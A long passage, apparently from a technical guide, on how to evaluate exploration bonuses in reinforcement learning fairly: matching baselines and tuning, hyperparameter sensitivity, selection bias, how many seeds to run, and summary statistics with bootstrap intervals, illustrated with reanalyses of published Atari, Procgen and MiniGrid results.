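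Most of ExpGen's gain in Maze seems to come from the exploring agent. When Zisselman and colleagues replaced it with random actions, the held-out score fell from 8.2 to 6.2, not far above PPO's. They also tried the more usual approach of adding the exploration bonus to the task reward and training a single agent. The best version beat plain PPO but did worse than ExpGen, so these results are weaker support for ordinary exploration bonuses than for ExpGen.

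ExpGen requires eleven trained networks, compared with one for PPO. Doubling PPO's training to 50 million steps raised its Maze score only to 5.8, so extra training of a single agent is unlikely to explain ExpGen's advantage. The researchers also chose, for each game, how many agents must agree. In five games they set this number to one, so any agent's choice is enough and the exploring agent hardly ever acts. The large gains are concentrated in Maze and Heist.

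### What to report

A held-out score needs the following beside it:

- **Level ranges.** Give the first level seed and the number of levels for both training and testing, along with the difficulty mode. If the test covers the generator's full range, say so.
- **Action rule.** State whether the agent samples, takes its most probable action or mixes in random ones, and use the same rule on both sets of levels. Giving both scores costs only a second test.
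- **Network tested.** Use one fixed network, normally the final one, and not a running average from training.
- **Seeded draws.** Fix and report the seed that picks the test levels, use several draws, and give the number of episodes in each. Every method should play the same draws.
- **Random floor.** Run a uniformly random policy on the same draws of training and held-out levels, and print its two returns beside the agent's. In games such as Maze, add the blind policy's score, which is a harder reference to beat.

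## Comparing implementations and baselines fairly

The score of an agent trained with an exploration bonus also depends on the code that computes the bonus, the base algorithm, and how much effort went into tuning the bonus and the base algorithm. If any of these differs between two experiments, the resulting change in score can be mistaken for an effect of the bonus.

Yuan and colleagues reimplemented several exploration bonuses in RLeXplore and compared their scores with earlier ones. All the scores are mean returns, and the RLeXplore scores are averaged over three training seeds.

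| Task | Method | Earlier report | RLeXplore |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-16×16, 10 million steps | No bonus | 0 (IMPALA) | 0.37 (PPO) |
| | ICM | 0 | 0.60 |
| | RND | 0 | 0.60 |
| | RIDE | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| DoorKey-8×8, 1 million steps | No bonus | 0 (A2C) | 0.22 (PPO) |
| | RE3 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| | ICM | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| | RND | 0 | 0.82 |
| 200 Procgen mazes, 25 million steps | E3B | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| | ICM | 2.5 | 5.9 |
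| | RND | 1.7 | 5.0 |

On the larger DoorKey task, plain PPO already scores 0.37, so the ICM and RND bonuses account for at most 0.23 of the 0.60. The summary table at the front of the paper leaves out the PPO score, and without it ICM and RND seem to go from useless to fairly good. RIDE beat its baseline by 0.25 in the earlier report but trails its baseline by 0.25 in RLeXplore.

Even the 0.23 difference is uncertain. It amounts to a total of 0.69 over three runs, so a single run changing from failure to near-perfect success would more than account for it.

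On the smaller DoorKey task, by contrast, the no-bonus score rose by 0.22, while RND's rose by 0.82 and ICM's by 0.63. A better base algorithm that lifted every method equally can't explain these differences. Either the new bonus code is better, or these bonuses work better with PPO than with A2C. Finding out which would require running both the old and new bonus code with each base algorithm.

The order also changed in the mazes, where E3B led in the earlier report but came last in RLeXplore. The table has no PPO row for the mazes, so it can't show what any bonus added. The earlier scores are below the 4 to 5 points that a blind policy gets in Procgen Maze, which suggests that those agents had learned almost nothing.

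Most of the earlier figures come from papers that introduced another method and ran these bonuses for comparison. The DoorKey-16×16 scores, for example, come from a 2020 paper on BeBold, also known as NovelD. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, so a score of zero in such a comparison is weak evidence that the method fails.

### Five details of the bonus code

Yuan and colleagues also tested how much small choices in the bonus code matter. They started from one common configuration, changed one choice at a time, and kept PPO's settings fixed. They ran each version ten times on Super Mario Bros. without the task reward and ten times on DoorKey-16×16 with it, for 10 million steps per run.

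**Observation normalisation** rescales the inputs to the bonus networks, either by dividing each pixel value by 255 or by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. The second method generally gave higher and steadier scores, and without it RND scored zero in Mario. RND's fixed random network can't adapt to badly scaled inputs, so its outputs may barely differ from one screen to the next.

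**Reward normalisation** rescales the bonus itself. Yuan and colleagues compared no rescaling, division by a running standard deviation, and min-max scaling, which maps the smallest bonus in each batch to 0 and the largest to 1. The choice affects how the bonus fades. If the raw bonuses in a batch are 2, 4 and 6 early in training and 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 later, they shrink a hundredfold without rescaling. With min-max scaling they become 0, 0.5 and 1 both times, so the agent keeps getting a full-sized bonus for states it knows well.

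Rescaling also changes the effective weight of the bonus, because dividing the bonus by σ and multiplying by β is the same as giving the raw bonus a weight of β/σ. A test that switches normalisation on or off without retuning β therefore mixes the effect of normalisation with the effect of a different weight.

**Update share** is the proportion of the agent's experience that trains the bonus networks. Yuan and colleagues tried 1%, 10%, 50% and 100%, and found that none was generally best. For RND, less training should make the bonus fade more slowly, which might help in one game and hurt in another.

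The bonus networks' initial weights came either from PyTorch's default uniform distribution or from orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of the vectors they multiply. RND was the most sensitive to this choice.

**Memory** means giving the agent's policy an LSTM, a network component that carries information from one step to the next. Some bonuses did much worse with it. Yuan and colleagues point out that an LSTM tracks the current episode, while most bonuses measure novelty over all of training.

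### The best settings do not carry over

The best settings for four of the bonuses show how little the two games agree:

| Bonus | Game | Observations | Bonus scaling | Update share | Initial weights | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | Mario | Fixed range | None | 100% | Uniform | No |
| ICM | DoorKey | Running | Running | 100% | Orthogonal | No |
| RND | Mario | Running | None | 100% | Orthogonal | No |
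| RND | DoorKey | Running | None | 50% | Orthogonal | No |
| RIDE | Mario | Running | Min-max | 1% | Uniform | No |
| RIDE | DoorKey | Running | Min-max | 100% | Orthogonal | No |
| E3B | Mario | Fixed range | Min-max | 10% | Orthogonal | Yes |
| E3B | DoorKey | Running | Running | 100% | Orthogonal | No |

Across all eight bonuses, 20 of the 39 best settings differ between Mario and DoorKey. Picking every setting at random would give about 23 differences, so the best settings for Mario barely help predict those for DoorKey. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since several options may have scored almost the same. Either way, copying settings from one game to another is not a safe substitute for tuning.

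The paper's text also contradicts its tables of best settings. According to the text, agents fail to explore without reward normalisation in almost every case. But in the tables, the best setting is no normalisation for ICM, RND and Disagreement in Mario, and for RND in DoorKey. The text recommends orthogonal weights for most bonuses, but the Mario table lists the default as best for six of the eight. Anyone reusing these settings should rerun the comparison first.

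### Five Atari games and a weak baseline

The RLeXplore experiments on Atari used PPO, sticky actions and three training seeds. The table gives the mean score over the last 100 training episodes.

| Method | Gravitar | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Seaquest | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no bonus | 1,060 | 43 | 88 | 942 | 392 |
| Disagreement | 689 | 0 | 33 | 6,577 | 468 |
| E3B | 503 | 0.5 | 66 | 8,691 | 0.8 |
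| ICM | 195 | 31 | −28 | 2,626 | 0.5 |
| PseudoCounts | 295 | 0 | 1,077 | 669 | 1.0 |
| RE3 | 130 | 2.7 | 313 | 865 | 0.1 |
| RIDE | 453 | 0 | −1.4 | 1,024 | 405 |
| RND | 836 | 160 | 46 | 5,989 | 545 |

Yuan and colleagues' table doesn't support their conclusion that exploration bonuses significantly improve performance in every game except Gravitar, because most of the bonuses also lowered the score in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture. The four largest gains in points are all in Seaquest, though PseudoCounts also raised the Private Eye score from 88 to 1,077. Seaquest can therefore dominate an average. Adding RND tripled PPO's mean score over the five games, from 505 to 1,515, but without Seaquest the two means are 396 and 397.

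PPO's own score on Seaquest also looks suspiciously low. Taïga and colleagues ran Rainbow on the same five games, also with sticky actions. The next table shows their scores after 50 million frames alongside RLeXplore's, with and without the RND bonus.

| Game | PPO | PPO with RND | Rainbow, epsilon-greedy | Rainbow with RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 942 | 5,989 | 4,916 | 5,037 |
| Venture | 392 | 545 | 1,460 | 1,435 |
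| Gravitar | 1,060 | 836 | 1,148 | 991 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43 | 160 | 553 | 2,790 |
| Private Eye | 88 | 46 | 128 | 320 |

In Seaquest, PPO and Rainbow had fairly similar scores with RND, but their baselines were very different. RND multiplied PPO's score by 6.4 and raised Rainbow's by 2%. In Venture, RND raised PPO's score by 39%, but Rainbow scored far higher without a bonus. In Gravitar, where the baselines were similar, RND lowered both scores.

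This comparison has several weaknesses. PPO's figures average three runs and Rainbow's average five, and the agents differ in many ways besides strength. Their training lengths also differ. Yuan and colleagues report training for 25 million steps in one place and 100 million frames in another, which is consistent with a frame skip of 4. If so, Rainbow had half as much experience as PPO. Training length matters a lot here, since Rainbow scored only 25 in Venture after 10 million frames.

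A method can also produce a large gain over a strong baseline. The CTS bonus raised Rainbow's score in Seaquest from 4,916 to 19,228 with the same budget of 50 million frames. In Montezuma's Revenge, RND helped the stronger agent more.

The base algorithm can affect scores far more than the bonus does. Yuan and colleagues report a mean score over the five games of about 500 for PPO and 800 for PPO with NGU. The published figures for R2D2, after 35 billion frames, are about 210,000 without NGU and 225,000 with it. Changing the algorithm and the training length multiplied the score without NGU by about 420, while adding NGU raised the score by 60% for PPO and 7% for R2D2. Yuan and colleagues describe their NGU as competitive with the original, but its mean score was less than 0.5% of the original's.

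Their comparison for Disagreement has a similar problem. RLeXplore scored about 1,500 and the original code about 100, and the table lists 100 million frames for both. But according to the text, they trained the original code for only one million frames.

### Why a weak baseline makes a bonus look better

One reason is simply that a weak baseline leaves more room to improve. Suppose the base algorithm solves a fraction b of levels by itself, and the bonus rescues a fraction q of the levels it would have failed. The gain is then

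gain = q(1 − b)

With q = 0.5, the bonus lets an agent solve half of the tasks it would otherwise fail. The same effect adds 50 percentage points for an agent that solves nothing without the bonus, 30 for one that solves 40%, and 5 for one that solves 90%.

An exploration bonus can also compensate for a fault unrelated to exploration. If a badly chosen learning rate makes PPO settle too early on a poor policy, almost anything that keeps its behaviour varied will help, but fixing the learning rate might help just as much. Reporting the improvement as a percentage makes the problem worse, because dividing by a baseline score near zero makes a modest gain look enormous.

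In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) measure this effect outside exploration research. Their system uses a language model to rewrite parts of a reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains agents with the new versions and keeps the best. They ran it on nine simulated walking and running tasks, starting from either their own implementation of the SAC algorithm or a stronger open-source one. The average improvement was 35.0% from their own implementation and 9.2% from the open-source one.

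| Task | Starting code | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Own | 5,094 | 9,054 | 78% |
| HalfCheetah | Open-source | 11,002 | 11,065 | 0.6% |
| Ant | Own | 3,733 | 3,786 | 1.4% |
| Ant | Open-source | 4,075 | 5,189 | 27% |

On HalfCheetah, the version that improved by 78% still scored well below the unmodified open-source code. The pattern reversed on Ant, so a weak baseline doesn't guarantee a large gain. The two searches also produced different programs, so this is weaker evidence than applying the same change to both baselines would give.

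The two versions of SAC had the same network size and settings, but their starting scores differed by 23% on average. A researcher who compared a bonus in one codebase with a baseline in another could easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of the bonus.

### Choosing the bonus weight

The weight β needs tuning for every bonus, because different bonuses produce numbers on very different scales. In the searches that Taïga and colleagues ran on Montezuma's Revenge, the best weights were 0.1 for PixelCNN, 0.005 for ICM, 0.0005 for CTS and 0.00005 for RND. The largest is 2,000 times the smallest, so giving every bonus the same β would not be a fair comparison. (Their printed list of weights for RND gives 0.0005 twice and omits 0.00005, the value the search picked, so the list probably contains a misprint.)

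The best weight for a single bonus also varies between tasks. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* compares ICM with fixed weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 on five MiniGrid tasks, with five runs each. Performance varied substantially with the task and the training seed. When the weight was too high, the bonus outweighed the task reward, and when it was too low, the agent explored too little.

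The paper uses a small network to set β for each state, trained to give more weight to bonuses that precede high task returns. This helped on four of the tasks but had no clear advantage in Empty-16×16, a large room with a single goal. Almost every return there is zero at first, so the network has little to learn from. This is a serious limitation because tasks with hardly any reward most need a bonus.

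The comparison may also have been uneven. The learned weight ranges from 0.1 to 2, but the method then multiplies it by 0.001. The paper doesn't make clear whether the fixed weights were scaled the same way. If they weren't, the effective learned weight never exceeded 0.002, a fiftieth of the smallest fixed weight, and some of its advantage may have come from a much weaker bonus.

A weight can also change during training. Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser (2022), in *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways to reduce it. One follows a fixed curve, for example from 0.05 down to 0.0005 over 20 million frames. The other adapts to the agent's own bonuses:

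β_i = β_s · min(G_i / H, 1)

Here β_s is the starting weight, G_i is the total bonus in the latest batch of experience, and H is the average over earlier batches. If the latest batch is less novel than average, the weight β falls. Bonuses tend to be very large at the start of training, which would keep H high and β low for a long time. Andres and colleagues therefore also propose averaging over recent batches only.

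Methods with different schedules are hard to compare if their papers don't report the schedules. RLeXplore shrinks the weight by a fraction κ at each step, following β₀(1 − κ)^t, but its tables of settings list neither β₀ nor κ.

### Extras that come with a bonus

New bonuses often arrive together with other improvements. Andres and colleagues list what accompanied nine published methods in their main tests:

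| Method | Base algorithm | Weight varies | Extra scaling of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | IMPALA | No | No |
| RND | IMPALA | No | No |
| RIDE | IMPALA | No | Yes |
| BeBold | IMPALA | No | Yes |
| DoWhaM | IMPALA | No | Yes |
| AGAC | PPO | No | Yes |
| D&E | PPO | Yes | Yes |
| RAPID | PPO | No | No |
| NGU | R2D2 | Yes | Yes |

The tests used MiniGrid, except for NGU's, which used Atari. The extra scaling of the novelty bonus usually depends on how often the agent has visited a state within the episode, as with RIDE's episodic count. ICM and RND didn't use such scaling, although both easily could. When RIDE beats ICM, its advantage could therefore come from its measure of novelty or from the episodic count. In Henaff and colleagues' test, RIDE failed to learn on MiniGrid without the count.

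The networks differed too. RAPID's agent used two small layers of 64 units, while the agents in the IMPALA tests of ICM and RIDE had three image-processing layers and an LSTM. Andres and colleagues therefore recommend testing bonuses with the same scaling, weighting and network. By the same reasoning, if a component added to a new method could also work with the older bonuses, they should be tested with it as well.

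### Giving the baseline a fair share of tuning

A researcher who tries fifty settings for a new method and one for the baseline is partly measuring the effect of tuning. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, describe a case where unequal tuning changed the result. In 2019, a method called SimPLe beat Rainbow on the new Atari 100k benchmark, but Rainbow's settings came from a benchmark 500 times longer. Another group then retuned Rainbow for the short benchmark, changing nothing else, and it beat SimPLe.

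Yuan and colleagues tried up to nine configurations of each bonus, plus a combination of the best choices, but kept PPO's settings fixed throughout. That was sensible for their aim of comparing the bonuses with each other, but it is less suitable for comparing a bonus with no bonus. PPO has its own exploration setting, the entropy coefficient, which rewards the policy for staying random. They fixed it at 0.01, and tuning it might have raised PPO's 0.37 on DoorKey.

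Taïga and colleagues kept Rainbow's published settings for every method to avoid favouring any one bonus. But researchers chose those settings for an agent without a bonus, which could still favour the baseline. A defender of bonuses could reasonably ask for a joint search over the bonus weight β and the learning rate.

The simplest fair rule is to give each method the same number of trial runs, of the same length and on the same tasks. The baseline's runs are for tuning its own settings, such as the learning rate and the entropy coefficient or ε. The rule isn't perfect, because an exploration bonus adds settings, so the same number of runs covers the possible combinations less thoroughly. But that is a real drawback of the bonus, and anyone who adopts it will face it too.

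Tuning and testing on separate tasks matters here too. Yuan and colleagues applied the best choices from their tuning experiments to eight harder MiniGrid tasks, with five runs each. They report progress on tasks that PPO could not learn without a bonus, which is better evidence than their scores on DoorKey-16×16, the task they used for tuning.

### Measuring how much tuning a method needs

Two methods can reach the same score after tuning even though one works almost anywhere with its default settings and the other needs a new search for every task. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure of this difference. A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses before training, such as β. They first rescale the scores in each environment so that 0 is the 5th percentile of all results there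 and 1 is the 95th. The sensitivity of a method is then

Φ = (average over environments of the best score with any setting) − (best average score with one setting for all environments)

Suppose a bonus has two possible weights and two test environments:

| Weight | Environment A | Environment B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| β = 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

Tuning the weight β separately for each environment gives an average of 0.85. The best single weight for all environments gives 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.20. Reporting only the 0.85 would hide how much of it came from tuning.

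Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO and six variants that normalise some part of its calculations. They tested each algorithm on five simulated robots, trying five values for each of four hyperparameters, or 625 combinations. They ran each combination 200 times per algorithm and robot, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs.

No variant clearly both improved performance and reduced sensitivity. Three of them normalise PPO's estimate of how much better an action was than expected. All three raised the tuned score, but they also raised sensitivity, in two cases by more than the score. This was surprising because normalisation is supposed to make tuning easier. The result also suggests caution about normalising bonuses, although the study didn't include any.

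A second measure counts how many hyperparameters a researcher has to tune for each environment to get 95% of the best possible score. The best-performing variant sometimes changed with the number of hyperparameters tuned. This matters for complicated exploration agents such as Agent57, which has 34 hyperparameters by Adkins and colleagues' count, compared with 25 for Rainbow and 16 for DQN.

Both measures depend on the choice of environments, and adding a few easy ones can make a method look less sensitive. The study also left out combinations that broke down in more than 10% of runs and, for the rest, averaged only the runs that didn't break down. Someone relying on a single run would face those failures. The sensitivity measure also needs many runs per setting, because choosing the best setting separately for each environment favors lucky scores. With three runs per setting, noise alone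 could make a method look sensitive.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues ask instead whether the ranking of settings stays the same when another condition changes. For each value of a hyperparameter, they take its highest and lowest rank across the conditions and divide the difference between them by the largest possible difference. They then average the results over all values to get a score. If three values of a weight rank 1, 2 and 3 on MiniGrid but 3, 2 and 1 on Atari, the score is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. A score of zero means the ranking is identical across conditions, so the old setting is probably safe to keep. Settings whose results overlap share a rank, so tiny differences don't count as reversals.

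The study computed the score for 12 hyperparameters with two agents on 26 Atari games, using 108,000 runs. Neither it nor the study by Adkins and colleagues covers β. Computing the same score for a few weights across MiniGrid, Procgen and Atari would show whether a published β is useful on a new suite.

To examine a single hyperparameter, it is often enough to plot the score against the hyperparameter's value. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a wide, flat curve means the method is easy to tune, while a narrow peak means it will be difficult. If the best score is at the edge of the plot, the search may have missed the best value. These plots are meant to help researchers understand the method, not to produce a score for claiming a record.

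### The winner of a search looks better than it is

When a researcher tries several settings and reports the score of the best one, that score is likely to be too high, because the setting probably scored highest partly through luck. The bias grows with the number of settings tried.

Suppose all the hyperparameter settings in a search are equally good, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1,000 points. The average of five runs then has a standard error of about 450. Taïga and colleagues searched 8 settings for CTS and 54 for ICM. With normally distributed scores, the best of 8 settings will on average look about 640 points better than it is, and the best of 54 about 1,020 points better. The method with the larger search would gain an advantage of about 380 points from luck alone if its score came from the tuning runs.

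Li and colleagues saw this bias in their own results. Each of their final programs was the best of many candidates, so they trained agents again with the selected programs. Across nine tasks for PPO and DQN, the score fell in seven and rose in two. The drops ranged from 0.001 to 0.071 on a scale where 1 is roughly a top score for the task. They report the new scores rather than the ones used for selection.

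Most of these drops are small, but so are many published gains. The bias may also be larger than the measured drops, because the protocol uses the same three seeds every time. A program that happened to suit those seeds could keep some of that advantage in the second test.

Researchers can keep lucky seeds from inflating the reported scores by using the tuning runs only to choose settings. They then fix those settings, retrain every method, including the baseline, with new seeds, and report only the new runs. New seeds do not remove the advantage of having tuned on the test task, so researchers also need to tune on separate tasks.

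### Checking the baseline against public runs

Before adding a bonus, a researcher can check whether the baseline performs as well as it should by comparing it with published runs. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) is a public collection of about 25,000 training runs, including runs on Atari, Procgen and MiniGrid. Each run comes with its full settings, software versions and exact command, including the seed. For runs made with the CleanRL library, a tool prints the commands needed to repeat them.

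If a new PPO baseline scores far below public PPO runs under the same rules, it probably has a fault, and a gain from adding a reward bonus would mean little until someone finds it. This comparison works only if settings such as sticky actions and the treatment of lost lives match, since their defaults differ between libraries.

Public runs can also replace some new baseline runs, but only if the code is the same apart from the change being tested. To demonstrate this, Huang and colleagues took the exact code and command of existing PPO runs, changed only how PPO calculates the targets for its value network, and ran the new version on 15 tasks. It did worse on Atari and about as well on the other tasks. Someone who added a bonus to PPO with this weaker calculation and compared it with a public run of standard PPO could wrongly conclude that the bonus hurts performance.

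## Choosing the number of runs and the statistics

A researcher who has matched the code, tuning and rules of two methods still has to decide how many times to train each one. Agents that differ only in their training seed soon act differently and then learn from different experience, as Nagarajan and colleagues' Breakout runs showed. Sparse rewards widen these differences, because an agent that reaches the reward early can start learning from it while an otherwise identical agent is still receiving zero reward.

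Li and colleagues trained one of their programs three times on a task in which a simulated robot arm picks up an object and puts it somewhere else. The returns were 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. Their mean, 965, is 141 times the baseline's, but it isn't close to any of the three returns.

### Ten identical runs in two groups

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained the algorithm TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test comparing them gave p = 0.0016.

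That p-value probably exaggerates the difference, because Henderson and colleagues averaged the test over all of training, and neighbouring points on a learning curve are not independent. With a valid test, a random split of identically configured runs gives a p-value below 0.05 only about once in 20 tries. Still, the example shows how much two averages of five runs can differ when the algorithm is unchanged.

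Their comparison of ACKTR and DDPG on a walking robot is more typical. ACKTR averaged 2,285 over five runs and DDPG 1,582, a lead of 44%. The 95% confidence interval for that lead ran from −81% to +112%, so the data were compatible with either algorithm being much better.

Henderson and colleagues also criticise papers that report only the best few of their runs. If a method reaches the goal in three runs out of ten, averaging only the best three raises the reported success rate from 30% to 100%.

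### Variation within one trained agent

A trained agent's score can also vary from one episode to the next. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Tosch and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms on five Atari games without sticky actions, using ten training seeds for each combination of algorithm and game. They then ran each trained agent for 100 episodes.

The shape of the score distribution differed from case to case. In Seaquest, agents trained with ACKTR had similar distributions whatever their seed, so most of the variation was between games played by the same agent. In Space Invaders, the combined scores of the PPO agents had two peaks, but only because some agents were better than others. In Q\*bert, the scores of each individual A2C agent had two peaks. Their mean score of 2,425 fell between the peaks, and few games ended with a score near it.

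Clary and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of scores, which is cheap because playing more games takes far less computing than training more agents. But extra games can't replace extra runs. If the scores vary by σ_run between trained agents and by σ_game between games, the standard error of the mean over R agents and G games each is

√(σ_run²/R + σ_game²/(R·G))

Suppose σ_run is 50 points and σ_game is 100. Ten agents playing 100 games each give a standard error of 16. Treating all 1,000 games as independent would give 3.5, making the result look more than four times as precise as it is. Playing ten times as many games per agent would barely change the correct standard error, while training 40 agents instead of ten would halve it.

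### How many runs a difference needs

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, treat choosing the number of runs as a problem of statistical power. A comparison can produce a false positive, where the researcher reports a difference between two methods that perform equally well, or a false negative, where the researcher misses a real difference. The significance level α, usually 5%, sets the rate of false positives. Power is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size, so it equals one minus the rate of false negatives. A stricter α lowers power if the number of runs stays the same, and adding runs raises it.

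They recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to vary by different amounts:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/N + s₂²/N)

Here x̄ is a method's mean score, s its standard deviation between runs, and N the number of runs per method. In their example, two algorithms trained five times each on HalfCheetah gave p = 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points. Both results count as significant, although the algorithms perform equally well. A 5% threshold allows this error in one of every 20 comparisons between equal methods.

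For scores that are roughly normally distributed, the number of runs each method needs is

n = 2σ²(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, β is the rate of false negatives, and the z values come from the normal distribution. With α at 5% and power at 80%, this comes to about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)². *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to using reinforcement learning to refine models that have already had their main training, applies the calculation to a σ of 0.05:

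| Difference to detect | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16 |
| 0.03 | 44 |
| 0.02 | 99 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. When the formula gives a small number of runs, it is a slight underestimate, because the formula treats σ as known.

In practice, researchers have to estimate σ from a few early runs, and the estimate can be far off. With five normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval for σ extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Since n depends on σ², if the estimate calls for 20 runs, the number needed could be anywhere from 7 to 165. It is safer to estimate σ from a larger set of public runs of the same base algorithm, although adding an exploration bonus can change σ.

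### How fast the uncertainty shrinks

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured how the 95% confidence interval narrows as runs are added. CRAX is a set of simulated robot tasks in which the agent has to earn reward while limiting unsafe behaviour. The researchers trained eight algorithms on eight tasks, with 20 runs per combination. Averaged over the tasks, the interval was ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five.

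Tomilin and colleagues conclude that runs beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, but use ten in their main experiments. Five runs may be enough to describe one method, but that is a weak rule for comparing two. If each method's interval extends 22% of the mean to either side, the interval for the difference extends about 31%, so five runs can't reliably separate methods whose scores differ by 20%.

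The width of the interval also varied widely between tasks. With ten runs, it extended about 5% either side of the mean on two navigation tasks and about 30% on three others. In another comparison, on Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was wider with 20 runs than with three because the first three runs had agreed by chance. A narrow interval from three runs is therefore not a good reason to stop adding runs.

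These tasks give the agent frequent feedback, so sparse-reward tasks may need more runs.

### Summarising a whole suite

On a suite such as Atari, researchers also have to combine scores from many games. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested the usual summary statistics on the 26 games of Atari 100k. They trained each of six agents 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to see what a researcher with fewer runs would have reported.

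The median score over games was substantially uncertain even with 50 runs per game, and it was biased when there were few runs. For an agent called SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the median with 100 by about 0.03, more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over the next method. Another test compared SPR with a copy whose scores had been raised by a fixed percentage. With the median, detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100.

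They recommend four other measures. Let x_{m,n} be the human-normalised score of run n on task m, where 1 is human level. There are M tasks and N runs per task.

The **interquartile mean** pools all M × N scores, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. A few enormous scores can't dominate it as they can the ordinary mean, and it varies less than the median.

The **optimality gap** works like the human gap in Dabney and colleagues' Atari results. It is the average shortfall below a target, normally 1:

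gap = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ max(1 − x_{m,n}, 0)

A **performance profile** is a curve showing the share of runs that score above each threshold τ:

F̂(τ) = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1[x_{m,n} > τ]

The term in brackets is 1 when the score is above τ and 0 otherwise. A method whose curve is higher throughout is better at every threshold. When curves cross, each method is stronger at the thresholds where its curve is higher.

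The **probability of improvement** compares every run of method X with every run of method Y on the same task, then averages over tasks:

P(X > Y) = (1/M) Σₘ (1/NK) Σᵢ Σⱼ S(x_{m,i}, y_{m,j})

K is the number of runs of Y, and S is 1 if X has the higher score, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. This measure does not depend on the size of the improvement, so a method that scores 1% higher in every run gets the same value as one that scores twice as high.

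### Putting an interval around the summary

All four measures need a confidence interval. Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment by drawing new samples from the existing runs:

1. For each task, draw N runs at random from the N available, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the chosen measure from all the drawn runs.
3. Repeat many times. They used 50,000 repetitions for summaries such as the interquartile mean.
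4. Take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results.

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of experiments. On Atari 100k, intervals for scores over all 26 games came close to this with five to ten runs per game, but were too narrow with three. Intervals for a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games even 30 were not enough. Reliable results on large suites therefore don't show that a bootstrap interval from five runs on one MiniGrid task is reliable.

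Like Castro's intervals, these intervals don't account for the choice of games. When Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games, the intervals became much wider. The wider intervals are appropriate for claims about Atari-like games in general, and the narrower ones for claims about only the games tested.

### Published comparisons that changed

Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed results from several benchmarks and found that many reported improvements were uncertain or wrong.

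| Benchmark | Published claim | Result of the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k | OTR beats DER | DER may be better |
| Atari 100k | CURL beats DER | DER is better under the same scoring rule |
| Atari, 200 million frames | M-IQN has a higher median than Rainbow | The intervals overlap heavily |
| Atari, 200 million frames | C51 is much better than DQN | The intervals overlap when DQN uses a newer optimiser |
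| Procgen | UCB-DrAC beats PLR | The probability of improvement is only 40–50% |

CURL's published advantage over DER came from unequal scoring, which more training runs would not have fixed. CURL's score was the highest of ten evaluations during training, while DER's was not. When scored the same way, DER did far better than the published CURL result.

Overlapping intervals are less conclusive. If two methods have intervals of equal width, their difference becomes significant when the means are about 1.4 half-widths apart, but the intervals overlap until the means are two half-widths apart. Agarwal and colleagues therefore advise calculating an interval for the difference when two intervals overlap.

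The choice of measure could also change how the methods ranked. On the full Atari suite, newer algorithms tended to do better on average but worse in games where they were below human level. This matters for exploration research because many of those games have rewards that are hard to find. For such games, Agarwal and colleagues suggest also reporting the mean of the lowest quarter of the runs.

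They advise against significance tests because researchers often read p > 0.05 as proof that there is no difference. For example, SPR's lead over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs showed it was real. Colas and colleagues, by contrast, base their advice on such tests. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a suitable 95% interval for the difference that excludes zero corresponds to a significant result at the 5% level. The interval is more useful because it also shows how large the difference might be.

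### When a run either succeeds or fails

Scores on many exploration tasks fall into two groups, because a run either finds the reward and learns to reach it again or finishes near zero. The earlier calculation of the chance of a first reward showed that identical runs can end up in either group. If each run has a 63% chance of success, all five runs in an experiment will succeed 10% of the time, and two or fewer will succeed 27% of the time.

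A t-test suits such scores poorly because they are far from normally distributed. The bootstrap can fail completely. If all five runs score zero, every resample contains only zeros and the 95% interval is zero to zero, even though a method with a 45% success rate would fail five times in a row about 5% of the time.

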